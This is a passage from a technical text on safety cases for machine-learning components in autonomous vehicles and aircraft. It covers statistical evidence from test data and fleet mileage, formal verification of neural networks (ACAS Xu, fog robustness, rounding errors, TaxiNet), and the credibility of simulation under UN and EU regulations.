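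One likely reason is that they label cells that contain no data by a vote of the model's own predictions, so a cell where the model is consistently wrong counts as correct. The published upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, is also doubtful. It matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the reported variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance. That would put the limit at about 0.9%, unless the column headed as variance actually holds standard deviations. Even the higher figure is half the test error.

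Images have too many cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the image data to 8 or 16 dimensions, estimate the profile there and test a random sample of cells. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the robot's detector on deliberately altered images made it more robust but cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the assessment suggested that this could make it less reliable overall. They state their assumptions and admit that it is hard to justify treating the cell estimates as independent.

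In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) use much larger cells, called situations, which are combinations of conditions such as fog at dawn or dusk. They count successes and failures in each situation and report an estimate with an uncertainty that shrinks as the counts grow. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. They then weight the estimates by how often the situations occur. To test the method, they trained a YOLOv12 detector on the BDD100K driving images and counted how many labelled people it found in the validation images.

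| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The pooled figure does not show how low recall is in fog. With only 22 people in fog, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 10% to 44%, but still far below the figure for clear days. The method also treats those 22 people as independent, though they may have come from a handful of images.

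The weighted total was 65.3%, the same as the pooled estimate, with about 21 times the uncertainty. That uncertainty was still tiny, so a safety case that quotes only the total would mislead readers about fog nearly as badly as one that quotes the pooled figure. The list of situations is more useful because a developer can use it to decide whether to improve the detector, collect more data or keep the car out of fog. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that adding conditions leaves many situations with little data, and that their method gives old records the same weight as new ones and a missed pedestrian far away the same weight as one directly ahead.

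### Driverless fleets and human drivers

Comparisons between fleets and human drivers use the largest operating records. By 2015 Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously and been in 11 crashes. That was too few miles to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. The Waymo figure of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, which the Department for Transport cited, comes from 56.7 million miles.

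A percentage reduction in serious crashes needs a confidence interval because such crashes are rare. In a hypothetical example, human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over the distance a fleet drove, and the fleet had 2. The reduction is 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 98%, even if the figure of 13 is exact. This result would be good evidence that the fleet had fewer serious crashes, but it would give only a rough estimate of the reduction.

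The human crash rate used for comparison is never exact. People do not report every crash to the police, while a company can log every contact its cars make. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true total of 382. A fleet with 250 crashes over the same distance would be 32% worse than the reported figure but 35% better than the estimated one. Human rates also change as drivers or their cars improve. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The national average also includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, so it may be a poor comparison for a city taxi service.

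The required distance also depends on which human driver is the benchmark. Alcohol was involved in 41% of American fatal crashes, so a British developer held to the standard of a careful and competent driver would be compared against a lower fatality rate. Excluding those deaths but keeping all the miles reduces the rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raises the required fatality-free distance to about 466 million miles. This adjustment is rough because alcohol did not cause all of those crashes and drunk drivers' miles should also be excluded.

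At the average American rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would be expected to result in 0.6 deaths. A fleet no safer than average would have a 54% chance of recording none. Even a record with no deaths would only put the upper limit on the fleet's rate at about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but the safety case has to justify that assumption, because the rare crashes that kill people in a driverless car may not resemble the common ones that injure them.

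Much of a fleet's test mileage stops counting as evidence when the fleet moves to a new place or its software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them, and fixing a fault, such as driving into closed construction zones, creates a new version. A fleet that starts in a new city and drives a million miles without an injury has shown only that its injury rate there is below about 300 per 100 million miles, almost four times the human rate of reported injuries. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to argue that the earlier miles still apply.

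## Formal verification results as evidence

Even millions of miles without a failure only limit how often a component fails. Formal verification can support a stronger claim, that a network never makes a certain kind of error on any input in a stated set. If X is the set of inputs, N the network and Y the set of acceptable outputs, a proof establishes that

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y

Formal verification can prove that a machine learning model maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y. X can contain infinitely many inputs, which testing could never cover. But the proof doesn't apply to inputs outside X, and the author of the safety case has to argue that X and Y are the sets that matter for safety.

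### How a tool proves something about a network

Most networks that engineers try to verify consist of neurons that output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network with one such neuron takes a number x between 0 and 1, computes h = max(0, 2x − 1), and outputs y = x − h. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. If x is at most 0.5, the neuron outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is above 0.5, then h = 2x − 1 and y = 1 − x, which is below 0.5. These cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 0.6.

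The number of cases can double with each extra neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Tools rule out most cases without examining them, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Quicker tools bound each neuron separately. In the example, x is at most 1 and h is at least 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the limit of 0.6, so a quick tool's failure to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false.

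### Local robustness and closed-loop safety

The property that researchers prove most often about image classifiers is local robustness:

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, the label N gives x is y₀

Here x₀ is a particular image, y₀ is its correct label, and ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The property holds if the network still gives the correct label whenever no pixel value changes by more than ε. Some definitions use the network's own output on x₀ in place of the correct label. Under those definitions, a developer could prove that a network robustly misreads a particular stop sign as a give-way sign.

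Local robustness concerns a single run of the network. A closed-loop safety property concerns the whole machine as it moves:

for all s₀ in S₀ and all t ≤ T, sₜ is not in U, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, N(g(sₜ)))

The state s holds quantities such as position and speed. The function g gives the sensor readings in that state, N turns them into a command, and f gives the state one step later. S₀ is the set of allowed starting states, and U is the set of unsafe states. In words, the machine cannot reach an unsafe state within T steps from any allowed starting state.

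This is much closer to what a safety case needs, but the proof now depends on f and g as well as the network. For a camera, g would have to be a formula for the image it would take from each position, and nobody has an exact one. The time limit T matters too. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, closed-loop tools accumulate approximation errors at each step and so cannot give guarantees for unlimited time.

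### The claims behind a proof

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues give this pattern for using a proof, shortened here:

- Goal G8.2: Formal verification demonstrates that the system satisfies the safety requirement.
  - Goal G8.7: The stated properties hold in the formal model. (Verification results)
  - Goal G8.8: The analysis is sufficient to demonstrate the requirement.
    - Goal G8.10: The properties capture the intent of the requirement in the operating context. (Verification plan)
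    - Goal G8.11: The formal model sufficiently represents the system and its environment. (Verification plan)
  - Goal G8.9: The analysis is trustworthy. (Verification log)

Mathematics supports only G8.7. G8.10 and G8.11 rely on a written justification, usually by the people who want the assessor to accept the proof. G8.9 covers how the engineers carried out the analysis, including whether the verification tool had bugs.

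The 2025 version of AMLAS has the same structure as SACE, but Paterson and colleagues put the link between property and requirement in a justification instead of a goal. A GSN justification has no evidence beneath it, so SACE's use of a goal makes it harder for an author to leave the link unsupported. The claim in AMLAS is also that the properties hold in the learned model, while in SACE it is that they hold in the formal model. SACE's wording is more accurate because the tool analyses a mathematical description of the network, not the program that runs in the car.

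### Fog and the stop sign

Fog is difficult for the camera in the stop-sign example, and Paterson and colleagues propose to find out how much of it the detector tolerates. They use a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, built to check classifiers against changes that happen in the real world. It simulates fog by mixing each pixel x with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

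At ε = 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it shows only uniform fog. If a white letter has a brightness of 0.9 and its red background 0.6, white fog at ε = 0.5 changes them to 0.95 and 0.8, which halves the contrast.

DeepCert can test a network on a photograph at individual fog levels, using binary search to find where it starts to fail. This search could miss a failure at 0.3 if the network is correct again at 0.4. In its formal mode, DeepCert gives the network and the fog formula to a solver, which searches for any level from zero to ε at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If none exists, the network classifies that photograph correctly at every level up to ε.

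In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the detector's mean average precision falls below the required 0.90 once the fog parameter ε exceeds 0.5. If fog that thick never occurs in normal operation, they say, the developer may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirements. Each claim in the SACE pattern needs checking before an assessor accepts this argument.

For each photograph, the proof covers one line of images running from the clear picture toward blank fog. A picture of the same sign taken a metre closer lies on none of these lines, so the developer needs sampling to draw conclusions about other pictures. If the proof succeeds for all 1,000 verification photographs and they are independent, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that fog below ε would make the network misread no more than about 0.3% of pictures.

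The property may also not capture the intent of the requirement. It concerns only labels, while the requirement on the stop-sign detector also depends on where the detector draws the boxes, for which Paterson and colleagues suggest a different method. A network can also keep the right label in thick fog without recognizing the sign. In the DeepCert experiments on German speed signs, fog hardly affected one class of sign because the best networks assigned blank fog to that class. A proof that such a network keeps labeling the sign correctly would be valid even at a fog level where nobody could see a sign.

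The formal model of fog is also simplified, because it applies the same ε to the whole picture, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Visibility is conventionally defined as the distance at which fog cuts contrast to 5%. With a visibility of 100 metres, ε is about 0.45 for a sign 20 metres away and 0.91 for one at 80 metres, where the detector has to start finding signs. At 80 metres, ε reaches 0.5 when visibility falls to about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. A developer arguing that normal operation stays below 0.5 would therefore have to keep the car off the road on many foggy mornings.

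DeepCert's formal mode is more fundamentally limited by network size. DeepCert applied it to 30 test images of one class, using two small networks with accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%. It checked the study's most accurate network, at 98.8%, only by testing. The proofs gave the same fog limits as the tests for all 30 images. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such methods do not yet scale to many industrial networks. Their stop-sign example uses a YOLO detector, and its developer would probably have only test results for fog.

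The experiments also show why ordinary local robustness is a poor substitute for robustness to fog. For one image, a pixel change of 0.002 fooled the first small network, while the second withstood changes of up to 0.006. Yet the first tolerated more fog, up to 0.623 compared with 0.525 for the second. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on the same scale as the pixel changes, so a proof of robustness to changes below 0.002 covers no other picture that an 8-bit camera could take.

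### The network that runs in the car

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) gives a method for constructing images that exploit this kind of error, and argues that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic conservatively.

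More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem of rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the order of additions can vary with the hardware and software, so the deployed network is not mathematically the same as the one the tool analysed. An attacker could train a network that passes verification but misbehaves on one type of computer, which is a risk for developers who buy networks from others. Without such tampering, rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter most where the correct label scores only slightly higher than another, and a search for the largest provable ε ends at such a point.

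Compressing a network to run on a car's computer changes its weights, so a proof for the original network doesn't cover the compressed one. If weights between −1 and 1 have only 256 possible values, each can shift by up to 0.004. A neuron that reads a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 weights, so in the worst case its sum could move by about 12. The shifts mostly cancel, and the real change is far smaller, but engineers still have to redo both the proof and the tests. The arithmetic may be easier to handle in the new proof, because networks that use only whole numbers avoid floating-point error.

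A developer who has to keep floating-point arithmetic could prove that the correct label's score exceeds every other score by at least some margin, say 0.1, and show separately that rounding never changes any score by more than 0.04. Rounding could then narrow the gap between two scores by at most 0.08, so the correct label would still have the highest score. G8.11 should also have evidence that the weights, compiler and libraries in the car are the ones the analysis assumed.

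### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on verifying neural networks began with ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its rules filled a very large table, and researchers compressed an early version by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Katz and colleagues then built a solver, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network outputs a command to turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) calls Reluplex the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, and adds that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size.

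In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues use ACAS Xu as an example of formal verification, which showed that the networks' alerting regions were uniform and free of inconsistent alerts. But advising a turn at one moment doesn't ensure that the aircraft miss each other, because the network may change its advice a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop. To make the problem as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed every instruction at once, and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

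They defined an unsafe state as one in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. From every such state, they worked backwards one second at a time to check whether aircraft that started more than 60,760 feet apart could reach it. To make this possible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of the network, which left a finite number of inputs to try. The method only requires running the network, so it works for any type of network that has few inputs.

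The attempt to prove safety failed. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, even without rounding, let the aircraft come too close to each other. The flaw was in the early compressed prototype, so it is little evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. The case still shows that a developer could have had a valid proof that the network orders a turn, and the aircraft could have collided anyway because the claim that turns prevent collisions (G8.10) was false.

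Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. A developer could use this result to set the operating domain if the deployed system did the same rounding. However, the proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at the system's top speed of 1,200 feet per second each would cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, which could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, and a safety case would need that extension.

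### TaxiNet

Boeing's TaxiNet is an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline as it taxis. Its input is a camera image, so a closed-loop proof would need a formula for how the aircraft's state determines that image, and no such formula is available. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated version of the task in which the network has to pick one of 15 positions from a colour image of 240 × 320 pixels, or 230,400 numbers.

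*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses TaxiNet for excessive deviation from the centreline and describes using contracts for such networks. A contract specifies what the rest of the system may assume about the network's output. Engineers can prove the closed loop safe for any network that satisfies the contract, and check the network against the contract separately.

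The analysis also found that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a contract that holds in one may fail in the other. In an invented example, the aircraft stays on the centreline unless the network reports a wrong position twice in a row. If the network is wrong in 1% of bright frames and errors are independent, the chance of two consecutive errors in 100 frames is about 1%. If it is wrong in 20% of dark frames, the chance is about 97%. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so the chance in bright conditions is probably higher than 1%.

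### The EASA and Collins study

The European aviation regulator EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined whether proofs could count towards approval in a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, published in April 2023. They applied proofs and supporting statistical methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings on aircraft. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than one in steering. They concluded that formal methods could assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the objectives in EASA's machine learning guidance, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

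Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the proofs for this kind of bearing network in more detail in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They wanted to prove properties that hold for every possible input, such as that a small change in sensor readings never causes a large change in the estimate. To make this manageable, they proved the properties only around the points in their test data. They leave the size of the resulting error to future work, so the gaps between bearings pose the same problem as the gaps between photographs in the fog example.

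According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA's guidance requires applicants to show that a model is stable and robust across its entire operational design domain. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins has since presented a method that covers a whole input space. It divides the space into regions, proves that the network's error stays below a limit in each, and divides regions further where necessary. This works when there are few inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten parts makes 100,000 regions, but doing the same for each number in a 32 × 32 colour image would make 10³⁰⁷².

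The bearing network is still used to test verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes it with three properties to prove, and mentions that bearing estimates could inform pilots during flight. That use would need a new hazard analysis, however good the existing proofs are.

### Contracts in the safety argument

The ACAS Xu properties were plausible statements about good behaviour, but nobody had derived them from a proof that they prevent collisions. A newer method, VerSAILLE, which *Vancomycert* describes, starts from that proof. Engineers first work out which commands are safe in each state, and prove that any controller that chooses only among them keeps the system safe for unlimited time. They then prove one open-loop property of the network:

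for all s in S, N(s) is in A(s)

A(s) is the set of safe commands in state s. The guarantee applies to any network proved to issue only commands in A(s), and engineers need to repeat that proof if they retrain the network. The method's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. The guarantee still depends on the physics in the proof and on the controller knowing the true state, so the method suits small controllers, including some trained by reinforcement learning, better than networks that read images.

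Contracts also make it possible to combine proofs with other evidence in one argument. For the taxiing aircraft, it might look like this:

- Goal: The aircraft stays within a safe distance of the centreline in daylight.
  - Goal: It does so whenever the perception network keeps its contract. (Closed-loop proof)
  - Goal: The network keeps its contract in daylight. (Test results)
  - Goal: The aircraft uses the network only in daylight. (Tests of a runtime monitor)

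Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate the proof-based part of an assurance case. They use templates to turn written requirements into formal properties, check these with several tools and add the results to the case as evidence. This should help keep the case consistent with the software as it changes. Their proofs concern models of control software, so a learned component would have to be represented in them by a contract, and its error rate would still have to be assessed by testing.

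The strongest reason to use proofs is that they cover every input in the stated set. For a controller with a few input variables, that set can be the whole operating domain. If a complete tool cannot prove a property, it returns an input that violates it, which a developer can use to repair the network. However, solvers like Reluplex become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, according to *Bounding the Black Box*. They also need full access to the weights, so a car maker that buys a sealed detector from a supplier can test it but cannot use such a solver on it.

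When a developer combines proofs with tests, as Hawkins and colleagues advise, the most useful tests are those that check G8.10 and G8.11. For the fog proof, a developer could photograph signs in real fog, measure the visibility, and compare the detector's results on these photographs with its results on the simulated pictures. For a collision avoidance system, test flights could show whether the aircraft turns as quickly as the equations assume.

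## Simulation and synthetic data as evidence

Some situations are too rare for a test fleet to meet often and too dangerous to stage with real people. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles of city driving. A fleet that drives a million city miles will meet this about ten times. In a simulator, the team can run the scene 10,000 times and vary the child's speed, the light and the gap between the vehicles. Siemens, which sells simulation software, points out that the results count towards a safety argument only if the simulation is credible.

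### Three uses

Developers use simulators to generate training data, to test a component on synthetic images, and to test the whole system in a simulated world.

Synthetic training data need the least defence because the developer can test the trained model on real images, which will probably show whether the synthetic ones were poor. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2017) trained a car detector on up to 200,000 images from a video game and tested it on real street images from KITTI. With enough synthetic images, it beat the same detector trained on about 3,000 real, hand-labelled images from Cityscapes. Each synthetic image was much less useful for training than a real one, but the game supplied labels with almost no manual work.

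Testing on synthetic images requires the stronger claim that the component makes similar errors on them and on real images. SMIRK's developers had no check of this claim, since the network's training and verification images came from the same simulator.

A test of the whole system also depends on how the simulator models the vehicle and other road users. In open-loop testing, the system receives a recorded or scripted scene that does not react to it. In closed-loop testing, the scene responds, so a car that brakes late gets closer to the pedestrian in the next frame. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, distinguishes several set-ups by how much of the system is real:

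| Set-up | Real part | Simulated part |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | An early version of the algorithm | Everything else |
| Software-in-the-loop | Software close to the final version | Computer hardware, vehicle and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Final hardware of one subsystem, with its final software | The rest of the vehicle and the surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A test vehicle on a track or test bed | Some or all of the surroundings |
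| Driver-in-the-loop | A person at the controls | Vehicle and road |

A hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal an error that compression introduced into a network, while a software-in-the-loop test on an office computer may not.

### Credible for a stated use

A simulator that models braking accurately but renders crude images is good evidence about whether the car stops in time once it has located a pedestrian, but poor evidence about whether the camera detects her. The claim in a safety case should therefore state what the simulator is used for. The EU regulation similarly defines validation as the degree to which a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". A credibility assessment sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulator.

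In GSN, the argument belongs at an assurance claim point on the simulation results. For a car braking for pedestrians it might look like this:

- Goal: The simulator is credible for judging whether the car stops in time at crossings, in dry daylight, at up to 40 mph, given correct pedestrian positions.
  - Goal: The results come from the version that the team validated. (Release records)
  - Goal: The program solves its equations accurately enough. (Verification results)
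  - Goal: Simulated and measured stopping positions agree within the stated tolerance. (Track comparison)
  - Goal: The track comparison covers the scenarios that the safety case relies on. (Scope analysis)
  - Goal: The remaining uncertainty is smaller than the safety margin. (Uncertainty analysis)

### The UN framework

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, set out a credibility framework in its guidance on validating automated driving. The EU made a version of it binding in 2022. The requirements described here come from the 2022 EU text, and a 2026 amendment changed the annex that contains them. The manufacturer has to document five factors in a "simulation handbook": model management, team expertise, analysis and description, data origin, and a combined category for verification, validation and uncertainty.

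Management means storing every version of the simulator that produced certification data, recording who approved each release, and tracing each result to its version and set-up. Without these records, a team could validate one version and run its tests on another. The manufacturer must also justify its confidence in the expertise of the people who validate the simulator and those who use it. The approval authority may not substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's, so the expertise factor adds little independent evidence.

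In the analysis, the manufacturer states the test objective and the models' assumptions and known limits, and justifies how far it allows simulated results to differ from real ones. It also assesses how severe the harm from a wrong result could be and how much the result influences the system. These two factors determine which tools need the full analysis.

The data records cover the measurements behind the models and how the team calibrated the models, meaning how it adjusted their parameters until the output fit those measurements. An assessor should check that the team validated the simulator on different runs from those it used for calibration. A tyre model tuned to 50 braking tests will match those tests for the same reason that a network does well on its training data.

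Verification checks whether the program computes what its designers intended, and it has three parts. Code verification looks for programming errors, for example by comparing results with an exact solution. Calculation verification estimates numerical error. For example, a car braking at 2 m/s² from 16 m/s stops in exactly 64 metres. A simulator that uses steps of 0.1 seconds and the speed at the start of each step gives 64.8 metres, and halving the step gives 64.4. The error shrinks with the step, as it should, and the team can decide whether 0.8 metres matters. Sensitivity analysis finds the inputs that affect the result most. If a car travelling at 16 m/s reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s², a 10% loss of braking adds 1.8 metres to the stopping distance and a 10% slower reaction adds 1.6, so the team has to measure both carefully.

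Validation compares the simulator with reality. The comparison can use single values such as a detection rate, quantities over time such as position and speed, or events such as the moment the car begins to brake. The team may validate the sensor models, the vehicle model or the integrated simulator. The authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete tool.

The weakest point here is the requirement that the chosen scenarios be enough to show that the simulator performs "in the same manner" outside them. A finite set of comparisons cannot establish this, but a physical argument may. If the same braking equation holds at 20 and 40 mph, it very probably holds at 30. This reasoning does not extend to camera images, because rain on the lens may alter them in ways that nobody modelled.

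Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, carries it through to the results, and adds safety margins to match. The regulation suggests comparing the outputs of different modelling approaches to assess structural uncertainty. However, agreement between two simulators is only weak evidence of accuracy if both omit the same thing.

### Whether the framework is binding

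The EUR-Lex version of UN Regulation No. 171, on systems that assist a human driver, contains nearly the same framework as the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, but with "should" in place of "shall". For driverless systems, the drafters proposed in July 2024 to turn the UN guidelines into regulatory provisions on virtual testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024). The World Forum approved the resulting rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

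The main text, Regulation No. 185, was not yet binding after that vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027. A companion global technical regulation covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. It is not directly binding, but each signatory is expected to begin its own process of incorporating the text and can give notice that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A separate guidance document, with explanations of the credibility requirements, was still in draft before the September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

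The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in America, supports the global regulation but calls its draft rules on simulation credibility "extremely prescriptive", down to the qualifications of individual staff. It also objects that the rules set no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. The missing benchmark matters more to a safety case. No single benchmark could suit every use, since an error of half a metre hardly matters when following a lorry on a motorway but may decide whether a parking car hits someone. However, a manufacturer that chooses its own tolerance and number of comparisons can set them so that its simulation passes.

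Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, says in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that assessors under Regulation No. 185 will judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. One kind of test can make up for a gap in another, but where simulation fills a gap in the track tests, there are no track results to check the simulation against.

### What 300 paired runs can support

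In a paired run, engineers put the system through the same scenario once in the simulator and once in reality, and compare the outcomes. Suppose a car completes a million simulated runs without a failure. By the 3/n bound, its simulated failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. Suppose also that the team makes 300 paired runs and the outcomes never disagree. A real failure requires either a simulated failure or a disagreement, so

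real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + disagreement rate

The same bound limits the disagreement rate to 3/300, or 1%. The real failure rate is therefore at most about 0.0003% + 1%, or about 1%. Even a billion simulated runs would leave this limit at about 1%. Confidence in the combined limit is lower, at least 90%, because either of the two limits could be wrong.

All 300 real runs passed, so they would have given the same 1% bound without any simulator. On this evidence alone, the million simulated runs do not lower the bound. To lower the bound on the real failure rate to 3 in a million by pairing outcomes, the team would need about a million real runs, which simulation was meant to avoid.

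The bound also assumes that the paired runs are a random sample of the situations in the simulated million. If a pedestrian runs out in 1% of those situations, 300 pairs will include about three such cases. Even if all three pairs agree, the disagreement rate in these situations, which matter most, could still be as high as 63%. A team that wants a 1% limit in each of ten dangerous situations needs 3,000 pairs, 300 in each.

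Comparing simulated and real measurements can give stronger evidence than comparing passes and failures. Suppose the simulated and real stopping positions never differ by more than 0.9 metres in the 300 pairs, and the car always stops at least 2 metres short in the simulator. A real collision would then require an error more than twice as large as any observed. Statistically, up to 1% of errors could still exceed 0.9 metres, by any amount, so the team has to argue from physics that 2-metre errors cannot happen, for instance because the tests included the worst tyres and the wettest road in the operational design domain. This argument can be challenged, but it lets the simulated runs provide evidence that 300 real runs could not.

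### Simulated tests repeated on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched a simulator for dangerous variations of scenarios with a crossing pedestrian, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real automated car and a dummy. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

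The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests, since most of the failures it predicted were real. It was much weaker evidence of safety, because one of its 15 safe predictions was wrong, which would leave an upper limit of about 28% on the rate of such errors. The selected cases were also harder than ordinary driving, so these figures don't estimate how often the simulator would be wrong on a normal journey.

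### Neural and generative simulators

Older simulators draw scenes from hand-built models of streets, cars and people, while neural simulators learn from recordings. Some neural simulators reconstruct a recorded street so that the virtual camera can move off the original path, and others generate new video in response to the vehicle's or robot's actions. Their images look more realistic, which reduces the main weakness of synthetic images.

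Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used reconstructed scenes to generate views from positions near a car's recorded path, then scored driving programs on them. These scores explained about 80% of the variation in scores from a full closed-loop simulator (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier method that used only recordings. This suggests that pseudo-simulation, which takes less computation, can often stand in for closed-loop simulation, but the study did not test how well either predicts driving on a road.

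In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team used a video-generating model to predict how eight versions of a robot arm's control program would perform on five tasks, then checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, and helped the team find unsafe behaviour. A safety case needs evidence of how often a system fails, which is harder to get than a ranking. A simulator that halved every success rate would still rank the versions correctly, but it couldn't show that any of them fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

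Neither study measured how many driving failures found in generated scenes recur on a road. A developer who relies on such scenes would therefore have to repeat a sample of them on a track and report how often the failures recur, as Fremont and colleagues did.

The UN framework fits scenes generated by a video model less well than scenes from a conventional simulator, where engineers can check the code for braking against the equation for braking. A video model has no such equation to check, and it may generate a cyclist who passes behind a van and never reappears. Because the model is a learned component, its developer needs to show that its training data covered the situations it now generates. Such data may not exist for situations nobody has recorded.

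### When synthetic data repeat the developer's assumptions

Suppose the engineers who program the simulated pedestrians have them all cross at a steady pace. In reality, 2% hesitate halfway, and the car hits one in 100 of those. The true collision rate is one in 5,000 crossings, but a million simulated crossings will contain no such collisions. Comparing simulated runs with matching runs on a track won't help if the same engineers program the track dummy to cross at a steady pace too. Even a test of 300 crossings with real people has a 94% chance of producing no collisions. Recording whether people hesitate would expose the error much sooner, because about six of the 300 would hesitate and the simulated pedestrians never do.

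If a developer simulates rain by adding streaks to images but leaves out the glare from wet tarmac, a detector trained and tested on those images can score perfectly and still fail on real wet roads at night. Separate training and verification sets do not prevent this when both come from the same generator. A controller trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Synthetic evidence is strongest when it can be independently checked against the real world. If a simulated failure recurs on a test track, it is a real failure, even if the simulator is poor in other respects. Synthetic training images are demonstrably useful if they improve results on real images that the generator's designers never used. Simulation can also vary one factor at a time, such as the sun's angle over a fixed junction, and a few real photographs taken at different sun angles can confirm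 the trend.

A safety case could use the simulated crossings as evidence for the claim "The car stops in time at every listed combination of pedestrian speed and distance, if pedestrians move as the model assumes". A separate goal would be that the model includes the ways people move at the crossings where the car will operate, with recordings from those crossings as the evidence.

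## Explanations of a model as evidence

Data, tests, proofs and simulations concern what a component does but rarely show why. A stop-sign detector that has learned to recognise certain junctions instead of the signs can pass every test on familiar streets, but a developer who knew how it worked would not trust it on new ones. An explanation of a model describes, in terms a person can follow, what led to its outputs.

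### Kinds of explanation

Safety arguments have drawn on four kinds:

- An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to work through its calculation by hand.
- Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output, and a saliency map displays such scores as a heat map over an image.
- A counterfactual is an altered copy of an input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output.
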